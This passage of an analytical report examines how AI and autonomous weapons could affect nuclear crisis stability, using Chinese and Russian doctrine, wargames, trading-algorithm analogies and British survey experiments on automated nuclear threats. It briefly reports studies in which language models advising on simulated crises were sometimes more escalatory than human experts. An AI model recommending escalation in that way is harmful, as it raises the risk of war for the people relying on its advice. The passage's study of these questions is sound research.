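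**Negotiation.** Schelling saw that the fast side has reasons to reassure the slow one. He compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, a country might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, or visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise.

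An agreement about warning rules would be almost impossible to check. A rival can see a radar but not how much evidence its officers will demand in an emergency. A violation would become apparent only when missiles were launched. Schelling therefore expected governments to rely on changes in equipment, which others can observe. He also noted that some improvements in warning could lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

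Horowitz suggests a more modest measure, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. He models it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reduced misunderstandings between the American and Soviet navies. States would tell each other about such systems and about any accidents. This might prevent one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, though he expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

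### China's preference for speed

China offers the best evidence of a state that has chosen to react faster. Richter and Tom examined Chinese military textbooks, newspapers and technical papers in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. China's "early warning counterstrike" is a form of launch on warning. According to a Pentagon report of December 2025, China has several large radars and a set of infrared satellites that can detect incoming missiles in time for it to retaliate before they explode.

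Chinese writers have presented speed as a way to protect a small arsenal. A 2015 government white paper prioritized early warning and rapid response, and the 2020 edition of the textbook *Science of Military Strategy* called for keeping land-based missiles on high alert, with very little discussion of false alarms. Richter and Tom also found that an official Chinese publication praised the director of a missile research office for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

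Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, links China's nuclear posture to its ambitions in AI. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 Bulletin analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI as evidence that the writers worried most about false negatives. In the model, a state with few weapons has a large gap between F and S, so missing an attack would harm it much more than it would harm a state with hidden submarines.

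Richter and Tom argue that China probably has no firm rule requiring two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack before it retaliates. Chinese researchers want to use machine learning to combine readings from many sensors into one assessment. This could make the assessment faster and more accurate, and the system could keep working if a sensor failed. But it might also hide whether radar and satellites had each detected an incoming missile. Some Chinese analysts hope that AI will reduce false alarms without slowing the response.

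China has also shown signs of caution. An article in the army's newspaper in 2021 used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to let machines retaliate by themselves. They also believe it wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly to shoot them down, which would keep the most ambiguous warnings out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

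The evidence that China has no two-sensor rule is fairly weak. Richter and Tom are students working from public sources, and a paper about merging sensor data shows what engineers are studying, which may be quite different from the instructions in a warning centre. They acknowledge that no outsider can judge the matter with high confidence. The evidence that China values speed is better because it comes from several kinds of document over ten years, but the 2015 white paper came well before the present enthusiasm for military AI. China's posture shows how a state behaves when it feels exposed, but not that a rival's AI caused the behaviour.

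### Russia and preemption

Russian officials have talked about striking first more openly than Chinese ones. In October 2009 Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, told the newspaper Izvestia that the next military doctrine would not exclude a preventive nuclear strike on an aggressor in a critical situation. The doctrine Russia published four months later contained no such provision. In December 2022 President Putin said that Russia might consider adopting what he described as an American concept of a disarming strike.

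These remarks show that the idea has had senior supporters, or that officials find it useful to say so, but they are poor evidence of a plan. Russia's published doctrine has moved towards launching on warning, which still requires signs that an attack has begun. The debate within the armed forces is mostly hidden. Horowitz suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may come from a belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's. That belief would give Russia a reason to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, however fast the American nuclear force is.

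### What players did when their command system was exposed

Researchers use wargames to study nuclear crises because they can't observe leaders in a real one. The largest such study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), had 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

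The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off its neighbour's ability to launch nuclear attacks, and whether the team learned that the neighbour had the same weapon to use against it. Each side's command system (NC3) was therefore either safe or exposed.

| The team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
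|---|---|---|
| Could disable the neighbour's NC3, own NC3 safe | 41% | 21% |
| Could disable the neighbour's NC3, own NC3 exposed | 38% | 11% |
| Could not disable the neighbour's NC3, own NC3 exposed | 28% | 0% |
| Could not disable the neighbour's NC3, own NC3 safe | 28% | 0% |

No exposed team used nuclear weapons unless it also had the cyber weapon, though many writers had expected fear to make such teams strike first. Schneider and colleagues conclude that teams' overconfidence in their own capability was the greater danger. In terms of the model, the cyber weapon lowered F and the exposure raised S, but only the lower F led to nuclear attacks. On this evidence, strategists should worry at least as much about what the side with the faster force will do as about what its frightened rival will do, which is their usual concern.

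The restraint of the exposed teams is harder to use as a guide to how a country would respond to a faster rival. Some players said they held back because they doubted that their nuclear weapons would work. Such a country would normally expect its weapons to work if it fired them soon enough, so it would have a reason to hurry that these players lacked.

Exposure also led many teams to predelegate or automate the decision to launch, which better fits the worry about impatient procedures. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces as a warning to the neighbour. Another told lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Fear had kept the players from attacking, but these choices made an accidental attack easier. Under the second team's order, officers who mistook a technical failure for a cyberattack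 might have started a nuclear war.

The study found a striking contrast between teams with and without the cyber weapon, but the exact rates deserve little weight. If the teams were divided evenly, the 21 per cent represents about six teams. Only 16 per cent of the players said they had nuclear expertise. The cyber weapon was designed to be more powerful than any that probably exists. Each team wrote a plan and faced no live opponent, so the game could not produce the spiral that Schelling studied.

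CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes another set of games, which tested the effect of AI more directly. These were crisis simulations from early 2023, and the players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI, but this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Perhaps experienced people discount vague claims about a rival's technology. They might react differently to a specific report, such as one that the rival could now destroy their command posts in ten minutes.

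### Wars that fear did not start

History gives another reason to doubt that a faster rival would provoke a deliberate attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars since 1816 that began mainly because one side expected to be attacked very soon: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. States have often feared attack but have nearly always waited, partly because attacking first does them serious political harm.

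Reiter's finding that preemptive war is rare agrees with the model, in which even the faster side must think an attack more likely than not before it strikes first. The threat of nuclear retaliation should make leaders even more reluctant. But none of his cases involved two countries that could destroy each other in half an hour, and even one preemptive nuclear war would be a catastrophe. He also counted only decisions to go to war, so his finding is little help in estimating how often a false alarm might cause a launch.

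His finding also does not cover preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker in a few years, even if no attack is imminent. Preventive wars have been more common than preemptive ones. A state that saw its rival building a faster system it could not match might feel pressure to attack years before any crisis.

### How much depends on a secure second strike?

Horowitz expects states that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to avoid dangerous automation. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by it. He thinks most armed forces will be cautious in any case, because they want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation.

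Horowitz adds that an authoritarian ruler who distrusts the armed forces may prefer machines even if the country's weapons are safe. He also says that people's trust in a new technology often changes faster than the technology does. He expects early users to trust it too much, later ones to trust it too little after some failures, and experienced ones to judge it about right. He considers the first period the most dangerous, because leaders who overrate their surveillance may take chances in a crisis.

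Trusting machines too little can also do harm. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore a program that had correctly identified a false alarm. He still thinks that a little too much doubt about a good warning program could help protect against automation bias.

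Exaggerated claims about one system could also mislead both rivals. The fast side would set its F too low and the slow side would set its S too high, so both thresholds would fall even though neither side's weapons had become more vulnerable.

Horowitz's main argument is persuasive as a general tendency, but the American and Chinese records suggest that a secure second strike is not the only thing that affects how quickly a country prepares to launch. The United States has kept the ability to launch on warning for decades, even though its submarines are hidden. China has been enlarging its arsenal, which should make it more confident that it could retaliate, but it has also been building the sensors for a faster response. If Horowitz is right, China should become less interested in launching quickly as its new weapons prove harder to destroy. If it keeps the faster posture anyway, a secure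 second strike is a weaker restraint than he expects.

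## Fast conventional war and the pressure to use nuclear weapons first

A country whose nuclear missiles are safe from attack can still lose a conventional war. If it is losing, its leaders may use a nuclear weapon first to halt an advancing army or force a ceasefire. Autonomous conventional weapons could make leaders face that decision sooner by speeding up the defeat. They could also cause a nuclear crisis that neither government intended.

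### Losing before leaders can assess the fighting

Suppose a country enters a war with 400 air-defence batteries, and battlefield reports take three hours to reach its leaders. The table compares the effects of losing 10 per cent and 30 per cent of the remaining batteries every hour.

| Hours into the war | Batteries left, slower war | Batteries left, faster war |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 292 | 137 |
| 6 | 213 | 47 |
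| 12 | 113 | 6 |

Six hours into the slower war, the leaders think they have 292 batteries but have 213. In the faster war, they think they have 137 but have 47. By the time they meet and agree to ask for a ceasefire, they may have little left to bargain with except nuclear weapons.

Leaders who fear losing this quickly have a reason to decide in advance when they would use nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks the fear could push governments towards launch on warning and predelegation. He adds that time pressure makes people rely on quick, intuitive thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, instead of slower deliberation. Even in peacetime, a state may rely more on nuclear weapons as soon as it believes that automation has given its rival a large conventional advantage.

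Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control, and some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". In *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre warn that commanders who could not keep up would have to hand operations to machines, and might then be unable to limit the war or end it. Ordinary mistakes, such as firing on friendly troops, could grow into a catastrophe before anyone intervened.

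Competition might push armed forces to give machines lethal authority even if they don't want to. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes Robert Work, then the American deputy defense secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate such authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a less scrupulous competitor might force it to reconsider. A later American commission on AI urged the armed forces to be ready for military AI by 2025 and also warned of unintended escalation. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission's report devoted four of its 756 pages to reducing that danger.

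The singularity is still a hypothesis. Some defences already work too fast for people to correct them step by step, but they do narrow jobs such as intercepting anti-tank rockets. Whole wars also depend on fuel, ammunition and ships, which software cannot move much faster. A more plausible danger is a very fast opening battle that destroys the forces a country was counting on for the rest of the war.

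### Accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation

Accidental escalation starts with an act that the state never intended. For example, two nuclear-armed navies might be facing each other in a disputed strait when a software fault makes one ship's defence system classify a crewed patrol aircraft as a missile and shoot it down. The other side assumes the attack was deliberate and sinks the ship. The first side then bombs the airfield that launched the attack. Nuclear bombers are also based there, and the other side sends the surviving bombers into the air with their weapons loaded.

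Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that the enemy takes more seriously than expected. Suppose a targeting program recommends a strike on a communications centre that directs the enemy's air defences, and a commander approves it within seconds. The centre also carries orders to the enemy's nuclear missiles. The enemy's leaders lose contact with some of their launchers, conclude that a nuclear attack is about to begin, and order the rest to prepare to fire.

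Catalytic escalation is caused by a third party. For example, a government might hijack one country's armed drones and send them against a neighbour's nuclear base. The neighbour then bombs the drones' owner, which regards the bombing as unprovoked. Retaliation might come within hours, weeks before anyone could prove that the drones had been hijacked.

People on the spot can sometimes interrupt such sequences. CNAS gives the example of an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, which a human officer can interpret as events unfold. An autonomous system, CNAS argued in 2021, follows its programming even when the rules no longer fit the commander's purpose, so a government that deploys one in a crisis commits itself in advance to certain actions. Newer language models can at least interpret the order, but the games Payne ran give little reason to trust them to avoid starting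 a war.

### Command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

The communications centre in the second sequence is dangerous because it serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Horowitz doubts that rapid conventional defeat would necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, since governments already account for such defeats in their nuclear war plans. But he acknowledges that shared command systems complicate this argument, because they mean a purely conventional war could put nuclear forces at risk.

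An attacker has sound reasons in a conventional war to destroy radars, satellites and communication links. The victim can't observe the motive and may suspect an attempt to disable its nuclear missiles before launch. Automated targeting could make this worse. A program that ranked sites by how much military traffic they carried would tend to put sites serving both conventional and nuclear forces near the top, because they carry traffic for both.

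The pace of the strikes also affects how the victim interprets them. Suppose twelve sites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If the attacker destroys one a day, the victim can see after each strike that no nuclear attack has followed. Losing ten in an hour would look much like the start of a disarming strike, and the victim would have lost much of the equipment it needs to check whether it is one.

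Software could help here too, because commanders could give it a list of sites it must never attack. But the attacker has to know which sites are shared, and governments usually keep that secret. Revealing it might protect a government's nuclear links, or it might show the enemy where to aim.

### What automated trading shows about automated combat

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, argue that autonomous weapons would make crises harder to control. Their main example is a crisis in which two rivals' drone swarms are close to each other. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, because a slower response might mean losing the swarm. Sunlight on metal, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could set off an exchange of fire. Neither side can test its software against the other's, so nobody can predict how the two will interact.

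In April 2011 the price of a biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Suppose, for illustration, that one program always charges 30 per cent more than its competitor and the other always charges 1 per cent less. Each round multiplies the price by 1.3 × 0.99, or about 1.29, so a $100 book passes $23 million after 49 rounds. At one round a day this takes seven weeks, long enough that somebody may notice. If two swarms of autonomous machines answered each other's fire by a similar rule ten times a second, 49 rounds would take about five seconds.

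In the more serious "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a sudden collapse of share prices on the New York Stock Exchange. Circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far, stopped the collapse from spreading.

War has no equivalent of these circuit breakers. An exchange can halt every trader at once because they all trade under its rules, but no authority can order two enemy navies to switch off their weapons. A navy that paused alone would expose itself to attack. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade. The nearest substitute is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but it works only as fast as people can converse.

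In another respect, the comparison may exaggerate the danger. Trading programs can continue as long as their owners have money, but small drones soon run out of power and ammunition. A runaway clash between two swarms would probably destroy the swarms without involving nuclear weapons. The nuclear danger would come afterwards, when both governments had to decide what the clash had meant and whether another was coming.

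Altmann and Sauer also think swarms would make deliberate surprise attacks more tempting, because swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and can overwhelm a defence from many directions. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones called Perdix, which fighter aircraft can release in flight. Drones of that size could carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, far too little to destroy a missile silo but possibly enough to damage an antenna or a sensor. Altmann and Sauer accept that an attacker might have little confidence in disarming a nuclear power this way, but they expect the possibility alone to make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

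These dangers are greatest between rivals that both have swarms. Altmann and Sauer do not expect the same runaway interaction when only one side has autonomous weapons, although that side could still win very quickly.

### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to explore how such a conflict might develop. The game set China against the United States and allies including Japan and South Korea, at a future date when both sides had many autonomous systems. Fukuda describes the moves in an article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

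| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| China says it will impose its will on the region, and the United States uses a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
| Japan and the United States hold exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy | China watches |
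| On its AI's advice, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans are baffled, and the blockade fails |
| China begins unrestricted submarine warfare and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship | Japan and the United States send forces to hunt the submarines |
| China shoots down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft | Japan and the United States sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
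| China fires missiles at the Japanese and American fleets | The fleets suffer casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and machines were the most exposed to attack. China left many decisions to AI but still had crews in its ships and submarines. RAND judged the American and Japanese arrangement less likely to cause escalation, because people could reconsider and losing a machine gave them less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. But the arrangement also let China decide when to escalate.

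RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In Fukuda's account, two other problems seem at least as important, and a slow AI could have contributed to both. The Americans could not work out what China wanted from a blockade by a single ship, and China may have thought it could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft at little risk.

Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. This is risky because it gives machines more control when a mistake would do the most harm. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

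The game is useful for finding problems that planners had not considered, but it cannot show how common they would be. One escalation in one game is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The sides also differed in their goals and players as well as in their mixture of people and machines, so nobody can tell which of these caused the escalation. The study dealt with conventional conflict, so it cannot show whether the losing side would have used nuclear weapons.

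### Later games and the war with Iran

A CSIS study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) addressed nuclear use more directly. It simulated a war between the United States and China 15 times, with players who could recommend either nuclear use or a negotiated settlement. Repetition makes the results much more informative. If all 15 games had ended the same way, the true rate of that outcome would probably be above 78 per cent. The study varied China's nuclear posture and whether US forces could strike the Chinese mainland, but it did not vary the amount of autonomy on either side, so it could not isolate the effect of faster machines.

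Other games have compared machine advice with human decisions. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues found that models were sometimes more aggressive than experts, though the two groups' answers overlapped considerably. The scenario involved an American carrier group, many small Chinese militia vessels and a hypothetical AI-enabled weapon. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait in which the human team threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted merchant ships, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more defensive. The contrast with Payne's results suggests that machine aggression depends too much on the scenario and the model for any general rule.

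In a game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, expert players considered how uncrewed craft should behave when they meet Chinese ones. Breaking Defense reports that the players thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected or ignored them. This makes sense for avoiding collisions, because a predictable drone is easier to avoid whatever the other side does.

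Evidence from actual fighting is harder to apply. Depp and Scharre say American forces used intelligence and planning software in the war with Iran. This software advises people and does not fire weapons, but CNAS warned in 2021 that a race for speed could develop among decision aids as well. A staff that receives targets faster may expect its commanders to approve them faster. The war is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed government would respond to a rapid defeat, because Iran is not known to have nuclear weapons.

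### How fast machines could help to prevent nuclear use

Better information might calm leaders. In the example of the air-defence batteries, suppose software cut the reporting delay from three hours to ten minutes. Six hours into the faster war, the leaders would believe they had 50 batteries instead of 137, close to the true figure of 47. They would still be losing, but they could seek a ceasefire sooner. CNAS suggests that AI could prevent some wars by helping governments judge each other's strength and foresee the outcome. It also acknowledges that AI could have the opposite effect, because military strength that depends on software is harder to assess from outside.

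Cheap robots could also make a weaker nuclear state less dependent on its nuclear weapons. If it could stop an invasion with thousands of inexpensive drones, it would have less need to threaten a nuclear strike. Altmann and Sauer report that the price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had fallen from at least $10,000 to a few hundred dollars, and that autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy. They see this as a reason to fear proliferation, but it could also make such a defence affordable. The benefit depends on whether the drones are better at holding territory or seizing it, and Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to favour the attacker.

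A government may find it easier to forgive the loss of a drone than the loss of a crew, because it can protest, or shoot down a drone in return, without having to answer for dead sailors. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue instead that fewer deaths will make small conflicts between strong rivals more common, and that some of these conflicts will grow.

Both effects could occur together. If two rivals with crewed forces had ten clashes in a decade, each with a 5 per cent chance of becoming a major war, the expected number of major wars would be 0.5. If uncrewed forces reduced the chance to 2 per cent but raised the number of clashes to 20, the expected number would fall to 0.4. With 30 clashes it would rise to 0.6. Uncrewed forces would therefore make a major war less likely only if governments did not use them much more freely than crewed ones.

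## Automated nuclear threats: what the survey experiments found

A government that is losing a conventional war, or wants to keep land it has just seized, may threaten to use nuclear weapons. The threat is hard to believe if the other side could retaliate, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The government might make the threat more believable by giving up its power to back out, and a machine that launches automatically seems an obvious way to do that.

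Such a machine would be more dangerous than Perimeter, which required signs of nuclear explosions before launching. The machine would launch in response to a conventional attack, so the government would be automating a nuclear first strike.

### Why giving up control can make a threat believable

A threat is credible if its target believes the threatener would carry it out, and effective if the target gives way. Many scholars doubt that nuclear threats are either, except in self-defence. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded from the historical record that nuclear blackmail fails because threats made for offensive purposes lack credibility.

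Schelling's theory of brinkmanship offers a way around this problem. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains it with his example of two climbers tied to one rope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the fall would kill both. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in so that he steps back. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

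In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve or they will crash. Unlike the climber, who shares a risk with his opponent and hopes to tolerate more of it, this driver leaves his opponent with the only remaining chance to avoid disaster.

Governments can also raise the risk of a nuclear launch by putting missiles on high alert, making public threats or giving launch authority to junior officers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that in each case someone must still choose to launch, unless the equipment malfunctions. A computer launches when its conditions are met, however terrible the result, unless its programmers designed it to take the result into account. In theory, this makes automation the closest of these methods to throwing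 away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

### Why software is a poor commitment device

In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other throw away the steering wheel, but a rival state cannot see whether a launch program is running or whether someone can stop it. The rival may also doubt the announcement because it knows the leader has good reason to keep a secret override, since a false alarm could otherwise start a nuclear war.

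A demonstration would make an automated threat only a little more credible. A government could let its program fire an unarmed missile at a test range to prove that it can launch without a person, but this would not prove that the program was on during a later crisis or that nobody could switch it off. Showing the rival the source code might be more convincing, but Schwartz and Horowitz think governments are highly unlikely to do so because the rival might find a weakness in the code.

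They add that if automation helps a state to coerce others, states have a reason to falsely claim they have it. A public announcement puts a leader's reputation at stake, but this is weak protection against bluffing, because if the bluff works, the target backs down and may never learn that the machine was off.

The target may find the claim that a nuclear threat is automated more believable if the threatening state has a lot to lose, or if its ruler is an autocrat who distrusts the armed forces. Spies or intercepted messages might also confirm the claim. A state caught bluffing would find it harder to convince anyone the next time.

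The claim can still work if NATO only partly believes it. Suppose NATO counts abandoning an ally as a loss of 20 and a nuclear strike as a loss of 100. It should then give way if it thinks intervention has more than a 20 per cent chance of bringing a strike. If it thinks a human leader would carry out the threat only one time in ten, it should intervene. But suppose it also sees a one in eight chance that a machine is on and will certainly fire if it intervenes. The overall chance of a strike rises to about 21 per cent (1/8 + 7/8 × 1/10), and NATO should give way, even though it thinks the leader is probably bluffing.

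A commitment can influence a rival only if the rival learns of it before acting, so Perimeter, which Moscow kept secret, could not have served this purpose. If NATO's aircraft were already on their way when the announcement came, both sides might have already given up their ability to back down.

### The Estonian scenario

No government is known to have made an automated nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied such threats with survey experiments. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. A preprint appeared in May 2025, and the journal *International Organization* published a revised version in January 2026.

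They surveyed three groups in Britain:

- 800 members of the public in September 2023
- about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024
- 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024

The survey company matched the public samples to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. The party makeup of the MP sample was close to that of the House of Commons, with Labour slightly over-represented.

Participants read that Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia in 2030. In this scenario, the war in Ukraine had ended five years earlier with Russia holding large parts of eastern Ukraine. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain would be obliged to help defend it.

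Putin's threat came in three versions.

| Version | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and does not mention nuclear weapons |
| Explicit | Putin says Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack |
| Automated | Putin makes the same explicit threat and announces that AI will launch the weapon if Russia's warning systems detect the attack |

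In the explicit and automated versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on. The September 2023 survey also included sentences stating that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed those sentences from the later surveys because a real system might well have an override.

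Participants estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also rated their support for Britain joining NATO in crossing it on a seven-point scale, which measured the threat's effectiveness.

### Explicit threats worked better than ambiguous ones

In the first public sample, 35 per cent of respondents given the ambiguous threat thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent of those given an explicit threat, whether automated or not. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, support also fell for other military action that would not have violated the literal terms of Putin's warning.

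The MPs moved in the same direction, but less.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous | Explicit | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by accident | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The ambiguous threat was significantly less credible and less effective than the other two threats. When the researchers grouped the MPs into supporters and non-supporters of crossing the line, support was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one.

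However, the ambiguous threat always came first, so every participant saw the threat become more severe, and some may have raised their estimates for that reason. The explicit threats, unlike the ambiguous one, also came with confirmation from intelligence agencies. The direction of the result is believable because it appeared among both MPs and the public, but the experiments cannot show how much of the change came from the word "nuclear".

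### Automation added less, and less consistently

A better test of automation is to compare the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin controlled. Each member of the public saw only one of these two threats, chosen at random, while the MPs saw both in random order.

| Effect of adding automation to an explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change |
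| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant change | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

The 12.3-point increase in credibility is unlikely to be due to chance. If automation had no effect, the probability of a difference at least that large would be below 0.1 per cent (p < 0.001). This implies a margin of error of at most about 7 points either way. Strong opposition to crossing the line also rose, from 10.9 to 20 per cent. But this survey had the most forceful wording, and it was the only one in which automation made the threat both more credible and more effective.

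The 9-point change among MPs amounts to ten or eleven people. The published p-value is about 0.02, which corresponds to a true effect of anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. The evidence is weaker on the full seven-point scale, where automation moved the average by 0.18 points. The preprint gives a p-value of about 0.04 for that difference, but this appears from its notes to come from a one-sided test, which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

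Automation made MPs less willing to fight, which is odd because it did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Greater uncertainty around the same estimate would not change a simple calculation of expected losses, so this explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty itself. Another suggestion is that MPs thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The surveys tested neither explanation.

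The small changes in credibility also suggest that many participants did not accept that Putin had given up control. If a machine is on and will launch as soon as it detects an attack, the chance of a nuclear strike after a NATO attack should be close to 100 per cent. The MPs put it at 39 per cent, almost the same as when Putin would decide whether to launch. They may have expected the machine to fail, or someone to override it. In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system existed, but a real government would probably have much weaker evidence.

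Most participants' views on fighting did not depend on automation. In the first public sample, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing the line after a nuclear threat, depending on whether the threat was automated. If the MPs' scale ran from 1 to 7, their average answer still favoured crossing it. By the rule in the earlier example, an MP who sees a 39 per cent chance of a nuclear strike should support fighting only if abandoning Estonia would be at least 39 per cent as bad as the strike. Some MPs may think it would be, since giving way could destroy NATO, while others may not have made this calculation.

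### What the threat costs the state that makes it

Explicit nuclear threats made the British public see Russia as more dangerous. Compared with the ambiguous threat, they increased support for a significant rise in military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to any of these effects. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is because any explicit nuclear threat already produced strong reactions, which left little room for automation to strengthen them. The MPs' survey left out these questions for lack of space.

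These drawbacks may seem remote to a leader in a crisis, because extra military spending takes years to produce weapons, while the threat might stop an intervention within days.

Members of the public thought automation made it more likely that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO did not cross the line. The MPs saw no significant difference, perhaps because they were more confident that a government would test such a system before relying on it. The public's concern seems better founded, because the Russian system would have to recognise a conventional attack in the middle of a war.

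The machine would have to stay on for as long as Russia wanted to deter NATO, whereas a game of chicken lasts only seconds. If the machine had a 1 per cent chance each day of mistaking something else for a NATO attack, the chance of an accidental launch over a 30-day crisis would be about 26 per cent.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could help Russia by persuading its opponents to back down. This works only if Russia would switch off the machine once they did. If Russia would keep the machine on to protect the conquered territory, NATO would face the risk of an accident whether it fought or not, so the fear would give NATO little reason to concede.

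### From a questionnaire to a crisis

The surveys are better evidence about political pressure on leaders than about what leaders would do. Public opinion does matter to politicians. In earlier experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. *Coercive Nuclear Threats Under Domestic Dissonance* (Sukin and Seitz, 2026) examines how public opinion can both enable and constrain nuclear coercion. A British public that wanted to avoid a confrontation would make it easier for a prime minister to back down.

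There is also some evidence that politicians respond to such experiments as the public does. A review of 162 pairs of experiments by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found that over 98 per cent of the effects went in the same direction for both groups. But the Estonian surveys differed on whether automation makes a threat more credible, and the average MP is not an expert on nuclear weapons.

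An MP answering a survey reads a short, clear description of the crisis and faces no consequences for the answer. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a real crisis and amplify their psychological blind spots. A prime minister would also be consulting allies and receiving conflicting intelligence about whether the machine existed. These pressures could make an automated threat more frightening than it was in the survey, or easier to dismiss as a bluff.

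Leaders also have reasons to resist nuclear threats in public, whatever they think in private. Weeks after the MPs' survey, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that irresponsible Russian nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. The preprint goes too far in treating the MPs' answers as evidence against this claim, because the survey was about a different war and did not cover Starmer's private judgment.

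The experiments also measured only the target's reaction, not whether Putin or any other leader would agree to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The results come from one country and concern one adversary with a history of nuclear threats and semi-automated launch systems. A threat from a government without that history might be less believable.

### The authors' conclusion in August 2026

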